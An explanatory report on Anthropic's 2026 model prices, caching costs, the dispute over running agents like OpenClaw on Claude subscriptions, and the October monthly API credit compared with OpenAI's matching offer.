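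The difference shrinks once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, when all of Haiku's prices go up fivefold. Anthropic counts the whole prompt towards that limit, including tokens read from the cache, so caching doesn't help an agent stay under it. The worked session would cross the limit on its 55th call, which would cost 0.7 cents, up from 0.14 cents for the call before. Earlier calls keep their lower price. Over 100 calls, the total would be 46 cents on Haiku and $1.85 on Sonnet.

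The October cut made Sonnet more competitive with Haiku in these long sessions. On long prompts, Haiku's input, output and cache writes cost a quarter as much as Sonnet's, but its cache reads now cost half as much. Alderson's 100-call session, which passes 100,000 tokens on the ninth call, would cost $2.06 on Haiku, or 39% of the Sonnet bill, up from 24% before the cut.

Most work on Haiku should stay below the limit. Riley reports that, according to Anthropic, about 90% of requests to Haiku 4.5 had prompts of no more than 100,000 tokens. The percentage could be lower on Haiku 5.5, since the same text counts as more tokens and the model accepts prompts of up to 1 million tokens, five times as many as Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is cheaper for long prompts. Willison notes that its prices are the same as Haiku's up to 100,000 tokens but don't rise until 272,000, and then only to $0.20 for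 input and $0.75 for output.

The harder part of the choice is judging whether Haiku can do the work. In the benchmark results that Rijo collected from Anthropic's announcement, the gap between the two models depends heavily on the task.

| Test | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (coding) | 46.4% | 52.1% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline subset (operating a computer) | 72.4% | 83.9% |
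| Chartography, no tools (reading charts) | 46.4% | 61.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (multi-step command-line work) | 39.2% | 70.6% |

Even on Terminal-Bench, where Haiku does worst by comparison, using it for first attempts could save money. Suppose a developer gives every task to Haiku and passes the failures on to Sonnet. At the costs of the 40-call session, this is cheaper than using Sonnet for everything as long as Haiku succeeds on more than about 7% of tasks. But the developer needs an inexpensive way to spot failures, such as running the software's automatic tests. If a person has to check each result, their time will cost far more than the tokens. A failed attempt also delays the finished work. Riley reports that Anthropic still directs customers with complex agentic coding to Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

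Haiku can also save money as a subagent, a model that does part of a larger job for another model. Suppose that on the tenth of its 40 calls, the agent on Sonnet needs an answer from 30,000 tokens of search results. If it adds all the results to its history, writing them to the cache and reading them on every later call costs 16 cents. If Haiku reads them instead and returns a 1,000-token summary, the total is about 1 cent, including the cost of keeping the summary in Sonnet's history. Keeping the full results would have cost 25 cents at the old read price, so the cut reduced the saving from using Haiku from about 24 cents to 15. The developer gives up some detail, since Sonnet sees only Haiku's summary.

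## The dispute over running agents on a subscription, April to June 2026

The October price cut makes no difference to subscribers who run agents within their plan limits, since Anthropic bears the cost of their tokens. At API prices, those tokens can be worth many times the subscription fee, and an agent uses them much faster than a person typing. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic tried twice to move agent use onto per-token billing. It carried out the first change in April but suspended the second in June, on the day it was due to start.

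### What a subscription is worth at API prices

The research firm SemiAnalysis bought every Anthropic and OpenAI subscription to measure how much usage each plan allows. It ran long coding tasks until it reached the weekly limit, then calculated what the tokens would have cost through the API. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (2026), the $200 Max 20x plan allowed about $8,000 of usage a month, or 40 times the fee. Many people had assumed the maximum was around $2,000.

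Individual users have reported smaller multiples. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (2026), Willison used the tool ccusage to price 30 days of Claude Code on the $100 plan at $1,199.79, or 12 times the fee. Willison considered this moderately heavy use. *Claude Code Pricing* (2026), from the newsletter Product Compass, reports $1,588 in a month on a $200 plan, about 8 times the fee. That figure covers only Claude Code, and the author did about half of their work in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks.

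These multiples don't measure Anthropic's losses, because API prices are well above the cost of the computing, as Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* points out. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic breaks even on Max 20x when a subscriber uses 10% of the maximum, or $800 of tokens for a $200 fee. This implies that serving the tokens costs about a quarter of the API price. If so, a fully used Max 20x plan costs Anthropic about $2,000 a month, and Willison's month of usage cost it about $300. The plans can make money overall because most subscribers stay far below the limits.

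Agents make heavy use more common. A person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic had already dealt with heavy use in 2025, when some subscribers ran Claude Code around the clock. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". It introduced weekly limits that August, expecting them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

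### The April restriction on third-party tools

The best-known program running on Claude plans in early 2026 was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It can work all day without supervision, browsing the web, answering messages and running code. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 135,000 copies running by April.

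On Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced on X that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover third-party harnesses, the programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools. The change took effect at noon Pacific time the next day, according to *Anthropic says Claude Code subscribers will need to pay extra for OpenClaw* (2026). Anthropic applied the rule to OpenClaw first and said the other harnesses would follow. Subscribers could still use OpenClaw with Claude, but they had to supply an API key or pay for usage credits, which Anthropic then called extra usage.

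Anthropic offered each subscriber a one-time credit equal to a month's fee. Subscribers had to redeem it by 17 April and could spend it over 90 days on Claude Code, Cowork, chat or third-party tools, according to InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026). The company also sold bundles of extra usage at up to 30% off. Subscribers who wanted to leave could email for a full refund, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026).

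Cherny gave two reasons. Anthropic was short of capacity and wanted to prioritise customers who used its own products or paid for the API. Its systems were also highly optimised for one kind of workload, and third-party tools used them differently. Caching was part of the difference, and Cherny had contributed code to OpenClaw to help it reuse cached prompts more efficiently. One user, Jared Tate, told Cherny that careful settings had cut token use a good deal. Tate combined the one-hour cache with a "heartbeat" call every 55 minutes to keep the cached prompt from expiring.

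Steinberger suspected a competitive motive, accusing Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed product and then shutting out the open-source one. Steinberger also said other AI companies, including OpenAI, still let customers use OpenClaw on a subscription. But Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic, so its rivals had less to lose by allowing it. The competitive motive and the capacity shortage could both have been real. Anthropic's Cowork does some of the same jobs as OpenClaw, and Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already tightened its five-hour limits at busy times.

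Estimates of what OpenClaw costs to run vary widely. The German outlet c't 3003 spent $109.55 in one day of testing it on Claude's Opus model, InfoWorld reports, while Anthropic's average for a professional developer using Claude Code was then $6 a day. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* reports that a Forrester analyst who had been running OpenClaw on a Max plan put the metered cost at $25 to $50 a day and found it unacceptable. At $25 a day, a 30-day month would cost $750.

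The Next Web's estimate is much higher, at $1,000 to $5,000 a day for a single copy, but the article does not explain the calculation. As a rough check, Alderson's 100-call session cost $21.34 for 3.3 hours. An agent running such sessions back to back would cost about $155 a day, so reaching $1,000 would take six or seven such agents running at once.

### The Agent SDK credit announced in May

Under the April rule, plan limits still covered a good deal of automated use. Subscribers could build their own agents with the Claude Agent SDK or run `claude -p`, a command that lets a script give Claude Code a prompt without anyone at the keyboard. Some third-party programs, such as the code editor Zed, also connected to Claude this way.

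On 13 May Anthropic announced that from 15 June all such programmatic use would stop counting against plan limits. Anthropic would instead charge it at API prices to a new monthly Agent SDK credit. The credit would also cover Claude Code's automated jobs on GitHub and third-party tools, including OpenClaw. Chat, Cowork and interactive use of Claude Code would still count against the existing limits.

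| Plan | Agent SDK credit per month |
|---|---|
| Pro | $20 |
| Max 5x | $100 |
| Max 20x | $200 |
| Team, Standard seat | $20 |
| Team, Premium seat | $100 |
| Enterprise, usage-based seat | $20 |
| Enterprise, Premium seat | $200 |
| Enterprise, Standard seat | None |

Each user had to claim the credit, and whatever they didn't spend would expire at the end of the billing month. Colleagues couldn't pool their credits to run a shared program, and Anthropic advised teams with shared production systems to use an API key. A subscriber who ran out could continue at API prices if they had turned on usage credits, and otherwise would have to wait for the next month.

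The credit would have bought a fair number of small jobs. Digital Applied's *Claude Credit Overhaul* (2026), from a marketing agency that sells advice on AI costs, prices a ten-file code rewrite at 63 cents on Sonnet 4.6 without caching. At that price, the Pro credit would cover about 30 of these rewrites a month and the Max 20x credit about 300. The credit would not have supported an agent working all day on a larger model. At the prices in Alderson's example, $200 pays for nine 100-call sessions, or about 31 hours of work.

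### Free credit or price rise

Anthropic presented the credit as an addition to the plans. Lydia Hallie, who works on Claude Code, wrote on X that subscribers would get it at no extra charge, that their limits for interactive use would stay the same, and that programmatic use would no longer count against those limits. Anthropic also said the change supported the way most people use Claude.

Critics replied that the subscription already included programmatic use, and much more of it. Users on X made this point in a public correction attached to Hallie's post, and The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* likewise called the claim "you don't pay extra" incomplete. Theo Browne, whose company makes the affected tool T3 Code, accused Anthropic of disguising a 25-fold cut in usage as free credits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meanwhile offered new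 business customers two free months of its coding agent, Codex.

Hallie's statement and the critics' complaint were each true of different subscribers. On the individual plans the credit equalled the fee, so anyone who kept working as before and paid for the excess would have owed:

**Monthly bill = the plan fee or the API price of the month's programmatic use, whichever is larger**

For a Max 5x subscriber whose total use is worth $1,200 a month at API prices, about the same as Willison's, the effect depends on how much of that use is programmatic.

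| Programmatic share of use | Value at API prices | Bill before | Bill under the May plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60 | $100 | $100 |
| 25% | $300 | $100 | $300 |
| 50% | $600 | $100 | $600 |
| 100% | $1,200 | $100 | $1,200 |

In the first row, the subscriber gains a little, because $60 of use no longer counts against the plan limits. In the last row, the price rises twelvefold. OpenClaw users also stood to gain, because their plans had not covered its use since April. People who had built their work around automation stood to lose the most. One commenter on the forum Hacker News said that 99% of their use of a Max plan was non-interactive.

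Most of the larger published estimates of the lost subsidy came from companies with a commercial interest in it. Zed (2026) told its users that subscriptions had made agent use 15 to 30 times cheaper than the API, but didn't explain how it got that range. Digital Applied repeats the range and in one place attributes it to Anthropic, although its own text traces it to Zed. Product Compass also gives 15 to 30 times, but its author measured 8 times. If Cowork used as many tokens as Claude Code, that figure would roughly double, to near the bottom of the range.

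The highest estimates rest on an arithmetic error. Väinämöinen (2026), in *Anthropic's $200 Agent SDK Credit*, put the subsidy on Max 20x at 29 to 35 times the fee for heavy use of Opus and 150 to 175 times for Sonnet. Väinämöinen is an AI agent that runs servers for Pulsed Media, a Finnish hosting company, and itself depended on the plan. Its Opus calculation assumes 30 hours a week at 60,000 output tokens an hour, which costs $45 a week at $25 per million tokens. Väinämöinen treated the $45 as an hourly cost and multiplied it by 30 again, arriving at $5,800 a month instead of about $194. The same correction lowers the Sonnet estimate to between 5 and 9 times the fee. The corrected figures understate total value because they leave out cache reads and other input.

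SemiAnalysis was not selling an affected product and described its method, so its figure of 40 times is the best available estimate of the maximum on Max 20x. Browne's figure of a 25-fold cut is therefore plausible for someone who used most of that plan's allowance for automation, but it greatly overstates the loss for an ordinary subscriber.

The new boundary would also have been hard to enforce. Zed pointed out that its users could stay on plan limits by running Anthropic's Claude Code in a terminal inside the editor instead of using Zed's agent panel. Another developer, who replied to Väinämöinen's page, had written a plugin that operates an interactive Claude session as though a person were typing. Anthropic would have charged differently for the same work depending on how it was started, which gave heavy users a reason to disguise automation as typing.

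### The pause of 15 June

On 15 June, the day the new billing was due to begin, Anthropic announced that it had paused the change. Use of the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps would still count towards plan limits, and subscribers had no credit to claim. Anthropic didn't name OpenClaw in the notice.

Commentators looked to other events at the time to explain the pause. Ars Technica's *Anthropic "pauses" token-based billing for its Claude Agent SDK* notes that GitHub had recently moved its Copilot coding assistant to token-based billing, to the dismay of many users, and that Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing. *Anthropic Hits Pause on Claude Agent SDK Billing Change for Now* adds that a proposed class action filed the same week alleged that the Max plans didn't provide as much extra usage as advertised. Both articles warn heavy users not to expect the pause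 to last.

Anthropic said only that it was reworking the plan to "better support how users build with Claude subscriptions". It set no date for the new version but promised notice before any change. Programmatic use still counted toward subscription limits in October, when Anthropic introduced the monthly API credit alongside them.

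## The monthly API credit: amounts, rules and value

The October credit had almost the same dollar value as the one Anthropic had shelved in June, but this time subscribers kept everything their plans already covered. Anthropic said the credit was meant to help them build new agents and applications on the Claude Platform. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists the following amounts at launch:

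| Plan | Monthly API credit |
|---|---|
| Max 5x | $100 |
| Max 20x | $200 |
| Team, Standard seat | $20, within the team's cap |
| Team, Premium seat | $100, within the team's cap |
| Free, Pro and Enterprise | None |

Nonprofits and scientists on discounted Team plans get the same amount per seat as other teams.

A team's credits go into one shared balance, and Anthropic caps the total at $500 a month:

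**Team credit = ($20 × Standard seats) + ($100 × Premium seats), up to $500**

A team with three Standard and two Premium seats gets $260. If it adds another Premium seat, it gets $360 from the following month, because Anthropic counts the seats each time it grants the credit. 新智元's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026) says a team needs at least five Premium seats to get the full $500, but 25 Standard seats, or 20 Standard seats and one Premium, are also enough.

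Once a team reaches the cap, adding seats doesn't increase its credit. A team with 50 Premium seats gets $10 per seat, the same as a team with 50 Standard seats, although it pays five times as much. ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, which tracks AI prices, listed Standard seats in August at $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing, and Premium seats at $125 or $100. At those prices, a team below the cap gets credit equal to its whole subscription fee if it pays annually, or 80% of the fee if it pays monthly.

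### Claiming and keeping the credit

To claim the credit, subscribers have to link their plan to a Console account, which Anthropic calls an organisation even if it has only one member. Max subscribers can do this themselves in the billing settings on Claude's website. On a Team plan, only an Owner or Primary Owner can do it, and that person also needs the Owner, Admin or Billing role in the Console organisation. Anyone without an organisation can create one while linking their plan. Anthropic doesn't ask for a payment card. People who subscribed through a phone app have to claim the credit in a web browser.

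New subscribers can't get the credit until they have been on an eligible plan for seven days, presumably so that people don't sign up, spend it and ask for a refund.

Each plan can send its credit to only one organisation, and each organisation can receive credit from only one plan. Two Max subscribers working on the same project therefore can't combine their credits in one organisation, and a freelancer who keeps a separate organisation for each client has to choose one to receive the credit. Subscribers who want to switch organisations have to contact Anthropic's support team.

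Some subscribers could claim the credit on the day of the announcement. Anthropic had promised it for "this week", and on 7 October Willison posted a screenshot of the claim button. Others had to wait, and two days later Januschewsky's *Claude API Guthaben für Max und Team* (2026) warned German readers that the rollout would take several days and that they might not see the offer yet. 新智元 reported on 11 October that Anthropic's developer account had just publicised the credit.

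After the first claim, subscribers receive new credit each month, shortly after the plan payment goes through. Annual subscribers also receive it monthly. Unspent credit expires at the end of the billing cycle. Someone who upgrades from the $100 plan to the $200 plan mid-cycle gets a prorated top-up immediately and the full $200 from the next cycle, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*.

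Anthropic spends the monthly credit before any credits the organisation has bought. This order suits the customer, because purchased API credits last a year.

### What the credit pays for

The credit works with every Claude model on the platform. It covers the Messages API, the standard way for software to send Claude a prompt, and the Message Batches API for discounted batch work. It also covers the Playground, a page in the Console for trying out prompts, as well as Managed Agents and the Agent SDK.

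For programs that accept either kind of payment, it matters how the user signs in. The table shows which balance pays in each case.

| Use of Claude | What pays for it |
|---|---|
| Chat, Cowork and interactive Claude Code, signed in with a plan | Plan limits, then usage credits |
| Agent SDK and `claude -p`, signed in with a plan | Plan limits, then usage credits |
| Agent SDK and `claude -p`, with an API key from the linked organisation | Monthly API credit, then purchased API credits |
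| Messages API, Batches API, Playground and Managed Agents in the linked organisation | Monthly API credit, then purchased API credits |
| Interactive Claude Code through a Console account | Purchased API credits only |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry | The customer's cloud account |

The fifth row could surprise developers because purchased credits cover Claude Code but the monthly credit doesn't, as Anthropic explains in *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*. A developer who signs in to Claude Code through the Console and uses it interactively can therefore spend purchased credits while the free monthly credit goes unused. Anthropic's billing page makes no exception for `claude -p`, but its Agent SDK guidance confirms that the monthly credit covers it when the script uses the right API key.

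The credit also works in third-party tools that let users enter their own Claude API key, but not in apps that charge for Claude through what Anthropic calls linked billing.

Subscribers who have never used the API can start from Claude Code. 新智元 points to a built-in command, `/claude-api managed-agents-onboard`, that helps them set up and deploy a managed agent, which can then run on the credit. Anthropic doesn't exclude the hourly charge for Managed Agents from the credit. At $0.08 an hour, an agent active around the clock for 30 days would use $57.60, more than half of the Max 5x credit, before token charges.

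### How it differs from the May plan

The May plan would also have given Max subscribers $100 or $200 a month, but they would have had to spend it on automated work that their subscriptions already covered.

| | Agent SDK credit (May, shelved) | Monthly API credit (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | None |
| Max 5x and Max 20x | $100 and $200 | $100 and $200 |
| Team | $20 or $100 per seat, separate for each user | $20 or $100 per seat, pooled, up to $500 |
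| Enterprise | $20 or $200 on some seats | None |
| Agent SDK and `claude -p`, signed in with a plan | Would have used the credit | Still count towards plan limits |
| Direct use of the Claude API | Not covered | Covered |
| After the credit runs out | Usage credits, if turned on | Purchased API credits, if any |

A Max 5x subscriber might run scripts that use $600 worth of tokens a month at API prices, all within the plan limits. Under the May plan, they would have paid $600 a month, including the plan fee. Now they pay the $100 fee, as before, and get a $100 monthly credit to spend on the API.

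Pro subscribers get no credit this time, and large teams get less than Anthropic offered in May. A team with 30 Premium seats would have received $3,000 in separate credits and now gets $500. But the May plan never took effect, so these customers haven't lost anything they had before October.

Pooling makes the Team credit more useful for a shared product than the May plan's separate credits. Everyone with an API key in the linked organisation draws on the same balance, so a team can spend it all on one application.

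OpenClaw users can now also use the credit by giving OpenClaw a key from the linked organisation, but it may not last long. The Forrester analyst had estimated that OpenClaw costs $25 to $50 a day, and at that rate $100 would last two to four days. Cheaper models have come out since that estimate, so the same work might now cost less.

### How much work the credit buys

The 40-call session from the section on the price cut costs about 59 cents on Sonnet 5.5, so $100 of monthly credit buys about 171 sessions, or roughly eight every working day. At the old cache-read price, it would have bought 129. The price cut therefore makes each dollar of credit go about a third further on this kind of work.

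| Credit | 40-call sessions on Haiku 5.5 | On Sonnet 5.5 | On Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (one Standard seat) | 516 | 34 | 17 |
| $100 (Max 5x) | 2,582 | 171 | 85 |
| $200 (Max 20x) | 5,164 | 342 | 171 |
| $500 (Team maximum) | 12,911 | 854 | 427 |

These figures assume that caching works. Without it, the session costs $4.14 on Sonnet 5.5, and $100 buys only 24 sessions. Longer sessions also use up the credit much faster. Alderson's 100-call session costs $5.27, so $100 buys just under 19.

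Other estimates of what the credit buys tend to be higher because they leave out some of the input. 新智元 calculates that $100 buys 200 million output tokens on Haiku 5.5 or 5 million on Opus 5.5, but this would leave no money for prompts. In the 40-call session on Opus, output accounts for only about a third of the cost, so $100 would buy about 1.7 million output tokens.

Januschewsky does count input tokens, and prices three kinds of job without caching. On Sonnet 5.5, $100 pays for 7,143 short chat requests, 1,000 analyses of a 40,000-token document or 417 agent runs. Sending the documents in batches doubles the number of analyses to 2,000. The agent runs are much smaller than the sessions above. Each has 80,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, while the 40-call session processes almost 2 million input tokens.

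The credit is small next to what the plans allow. On Max 20x, it adds 2.5% to the roughly $8,000 of monthly usage that SemiAnalysis measured. Subscribers running personal scripts through the Agent SDK are generally better off signing in with their plan first and saving the credit for work the plan can't cover, such as an application that calls the Messages API.

### What the credit is worth to a subscriber

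On the Max plans, the credit equals the web price of the subscription. 字母榜 describes it as Anthropic handing back nearly the whole fee, at least at face value. Willison calls the scheme "really generous" because it makes it much easier for subscribers to use the API. But he thinks heavy API users get a better deal from OpenAI, which lets them put a Codex subscription towards personal API use.

Januschewsky is more reserved and argues that the credit pays off only for people who build something on the API themselves. That is right as far as cash savings go. A subscriber can't withdraw the money or use it to pay the plan fee. Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), which subscribers are asked to review when they link an organisation, credits have no cash value, and customers can't sell them or transfer them to anyone else. So the monthly saving is:

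**Saving = the credit or what the subscriber would otherwise have spent on covered API use, whichever is smaller**

Someone who uses the credit for an experiment they wouldn't have paid for still benefits, but their bills don't go down.

#### A Max subscriber who only chats or codes interactively

This subscriber saves nothing. The credit doesn't cover chat or interactive coding, and it can't pay for usage credits.

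Subscribers who also run scripts can save money indirectly. Suppose someone on Max 5x buys $60 of usage credits each month, and their nightly `claude -p` jobs use $45 worth of tokens from the plan limits. If they run those jobs with an API key from the linked organisation, the monthly credit pays for them and leaves more of the plan limits for interactive work. They could then buy up to $45 less in usage credits. The saving would depend on when they reach their limits, since the session and weekly limits reset at different times.

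#### A Max subscriber who already pays for the API

For a subscriber with a steady API bill, the credit is worth as much as cash. Suppose someone on Max 5x runs 200 of the 40-call sessions a month on Sonnet 5.5 with an API key. Before October, the sessions cost $155 and the plan cost $100, or $255 in total. Cheaper cache reads reduce the cost of the sessions to $117, and the credit covers $100 of that. The subscriber now pays the remaining $17 plus $100 for the plan, or $117 in total, saving $38 from the price cut and $100 from the credit.

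A subscriber who spends $30 a month on the API saves $30, and the other $70 of the credit expires. Irregular use also wastes some of the credit. Someone who spends nothing on the API in one billing cycle and $180 in the next has to pay $80, even though the two monthly credits add up to $200. They could avoid this by running part of the work before the first cycle ends.

The credit also changes which plan is cheapest for some developers. Pro costs $20 a month with monthly billing, so a Pro subscriber who spends $80 on the API pays $100, the same as the price of Max 5x. Max 5x would cover that API use and give them five times the plan limits. With an API bill of $100 or more, they would save $20 a month by upgrading. A developer who has no Claude subscription but regularly spends at least $100 a month on the API could add Max 5x at no net cost after the seven-day wait. This works only if the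 credit covers all of that spending, so it wouldn't help someone whose Console spending is mostly on interactive Claude Code.

#### A Team of 30

A team of 30 gets the maximum credit of $500 whatever its mix of seats, because even 30 Standard seats would earn $600 without the cap. The fees, however, vary a great deal with the mix. The table uses the August prices for monthly billing.

| Seats | Monthly fees | Credit without the cap | Actual credit | Actual credit as share of fees |
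|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Standard | $750 | $600 | $500 | 67% |
| 25 Standard and 5 Premium | $1,250 | $1,000 | $500 | 40% |
| 30 Premium | $3,750 | $3,000 | $500 | 13% |

If the members shared the credit equally, each could run about 28 of the 40-call sessions a month on Sonnet 5.5, or a little more than one every working day. Most may never need an API key, though, since their seats already cover interactive coding. The team is more likely to use the whole credit if it has a shared application. On Haiku 5.5, $500 pays for about 714,000 requests the size of Januschewsky's short chat request, which has 3,000 tokens in and 800 out. That could run a customer-support assistant for a fairly large business.

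The credit saves a team money only on API usage it would otherwise pay for, so a team must already spend $500 or more a month to save the full amount. The team also has to watch who uses the balance, because one member's badly configured agent could use up the whole month's credit in a few days and leave none for the shared application.

### Charges beyond the credit

Whether a subscriber can end up with an unexpected bill depends on how the linked organisation pays for the API:

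- If it has no purchased credits and auto-reload is off, API requests stop when the monthly credit runs out and start again when the next one arrives.
- If it has purchased credits, requests continue and use up that balance.
- If auto-reload is on, Anthropic charges the saved card each time the balance falls below a level the customer has set.
- If it pays by monthly invoice, Anthropic adds any use beyond the credit to the next invoice.

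Anthropic never charges this use to the Claude plan itself.

Auto-reload carries the most risk for an individual. An agent that ran Alderson's 100-call session over and over on Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $38 a day and use up a $100 credit in a little over two and a half days. Auto-reload would then keep charging the owner until someone noticed. Customers authorise these recurring charges in advance when they turn on auto-reload, and Anthropic doesn't refund credits.

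It is safest to link a new organisation that has no payment card and no purchased credits. In an existing organisation, someone with access to the billing page can stop automatic top-ups by choosing "Manage auto-reload" and then "Turn off". Willison recommends this for anyone who plans to use up the credit and doesn't want to risk a surprise bill. It doesn't protect credits the organisation has already bought, which Anthropic will still use once the monthly credit is gone.

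A hard stop could take an application that customers rely on offline partway through the month. Januschewsky advises readers to link the organisation where they do their real work, not one they use for testing. This makes them more likely to use the whole credit, but a live application usually needs a purchased balance or auto-reload to keep running once the credit is used up. Someone who mainly wants to experiment is better off linking a separate organisation with a hard stop, even if some of the credit expires.

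Developers should also check how their software handles timeouts. Anthropic doesn't charge for failed requests, but it does charge if the customer's software disconnects partway through a request that would have succeeded. If a program times out too early and retries, the customer can therefore pay twice for the same work.

Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that usage credits have their own auto-reload setting and monthly spending limit, so turning off auto-reload in the Console does not affect them.

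## What followed, and why Anthropic may have done it

OpenAI matched the subscriber credit three weeks later. Since 28 October, eligible ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers have been able to claim up to $500 a month in free API credits, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Willison said on 29 October that OpenAI was offering "pretty much exactly the same deal" as Anthropic, as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAI zieht nach* (2026).

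### OpenAI's matching credit

ChatGPT Pro costs $100, $200 or $500 a month depending on the tier. As on the Claude plans, the credit equals the fee.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| $100 individual plan | $100 | $100 |
| $200 individual plan | $200 | $200 |
| $500 individual plan | No such plan | $500 |
| Plan for smaller companies | Up to $500 per team | Up to $500 per workspace |
| Enterprise | None | None |
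| Wait before claiming | Seven days on an eligible plan | Seven days on an eligible plan |
| Unspent credit | Expires at the end of the billing cycle | Expires at the end of the billing cycle |
| Switching to another API organisation | Through the support team | Through the support team |

AI実用ラボ's Japanese guide *ChatGPT Proの無料APIクレジット、どう受け取る？* (2026) adds that subscribers must own both the subscription and the API organisation, and that both accounts must use the same email address. OpenAI prorates the first credit to the time left in the billing cycle. In the guide's example, a subscriber on the $100 tier gets $1 at first and $100 from the next renewal.

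Anthropic's Team seats also cost the same as OpenAI's Business seats. With annual billing, a Standard seat is $20 a month and a Premium seat is $100. With monthly billing, they are $25 and $125. The credits also buy about the same amount of work on Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol if both models use the same number of tokens, since their main prices are now the same except on very long prompts.

Heavy users may still do better with OpenAI. When Anthropic announced its credit, Willison pointed out that OpenAI also lets people use a Codex subscription for personal API work. Claude subscribers can run their own scripts on their plan limits through the Agent SDK, which narrows the gap, so the difference matters most for personal programs that call the API directly.

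OpenAI became more generous with its plan limits at the same time. At its developer conference on 29 September, it had launched the $500 tier and announced that it would halve usage on the $200 tier from 30 October (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). It cancelled that reduction just before it was due to take effect. According to KIberblick, it also doubled the allowances for Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, on the $100 and $500 tiers. On the $200 tier, it doubled the allowance only for subscribers on the lower of two existing levels, which brought them up to the higher one.

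### Plan names and prices since October

Anthropic changed its own subscription plans at the end of October. Max 5x became Max and Max 20x became Ultra, with the same fees and weekly limits, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Anthropic also removed the five-hour limit for Ultra subscribers with verified accounts. Most existing subscribers got this change first, while some newer accounts keep the limit until Anthropic verifies them to prevent fraud and abuse.

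The new names avoid a possible misunderstanding about weekly limits. In late November, Anthropic's pricing page listed Max's weekly limit as five times Pro's and Ultra's as ten times Pro's. Ultra therefore gives twice Max's weekly use for twice the price, and the "20x" in its old name presumably referred to the five-hour limit. Without that limit, an Ultra subscriber can leave an agent working longer without a break, but the agent will use up the weekly allowance sooner.

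The same page lists the same monthly API credits as in October, with $100 for Max and $200 for Ultra under their new names.

The lower cache-read price on Sonnet 5.5 appears to have lasted as well. Anthropic lists it at $0.10, and 字母榜 noted in October that the company had set no end date. OpenAI, by contrast, called its August price cut on GPT-5.6 Sol promotional and promised it only until 21 November. Sacra's financial profile *Anthropic* still listed Sonnet 5.5 at $2 for input and $10 for output in November.

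OpenAI's next move on caching was to make it last longer. Since 20 October, developers have been able to keep a prompt in its cache for 12 hours, with writes at 2.5 times the input price. Anthropic's longest option is one hour, at twice the input price. Suppose a developer asks four questions about a 200,000-token document, two hours apart. The document would cost the following, if it had the same token count on both models:

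| | Cost of the document |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 12-hour cache | $1.06 |
| Sonnet 5.5, no caching | $1.60 |
| Sonnet 5.5, one-hour cache, allowed to expire between questions | $3.20 |
| Sonnet 5.5, one-hour cache, renewed by a short call every 55 minutes | $0.98 |

Sonnet can be slightly cheaper, but only if the developer's software makes the extra calls on time. At the old cache-read price, the cost in the last row would have been $1.16, so the October cut also matters for documents that people consult a few times a day.

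### What Anthropic gave as its reasons

Anthropic said the credit was meant to help subscribers build new agents and applications on the Claude Platform. It said less about why it cut cache-read prices, and its announcement of the cut focused on how much developers would save.

The credit's rules fit that aim. The credit doesn't cover chat or interactive coding, where it would only have added to what subscribers already had, and because it expires monthly, they have a reason to start using it soon.

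Helping subscribers build things is also good business for Anthropic. Sacra's figures from the company's listing documents show that usage-based charges brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, while subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. About 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, accounted for 74% of revenue in that period. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

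If even a few subscribers turn an experiment into a product with many users, their later API bills could pay for a lot of free credit. The credit also costs Anthropic less than its face value, and nothing if it expires unused. If serving tokens costs about a quarter of the API price, as SemiAnalysis's estimate implied, a fully spent $100 credit costs Anthropic around $25.

The new credit may also be the replacement Anthropic promised in June for the shelved Agent SDK credit. But programmatic use stayed within the plan limits, so the new credit did not solve the problem of heavy automated use at a flat fee. Anthropic could still return to that problem.

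### Competition with OpenAI

The dates strongly suggest that Anthropic cut the cache-read price in response to OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after Sonnet 5.5 went on sale, with the same main prices but cache reads at half the price. Eight days later, Anthropic lowered its cache-read price, the only one that was higher than OpenAI's.

字母榜 argues that when OpenAI changes its prices, Anthropic follows. It points to Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released 15 days after GPT-6 Luna at the same prices for shorter prompts. Customers had also been asking for a cheaper model. In a discussion among Claude users a few days earlier, one person wrote that their company liked Claude but did most of its work on Luna because the API bills were so much lower.

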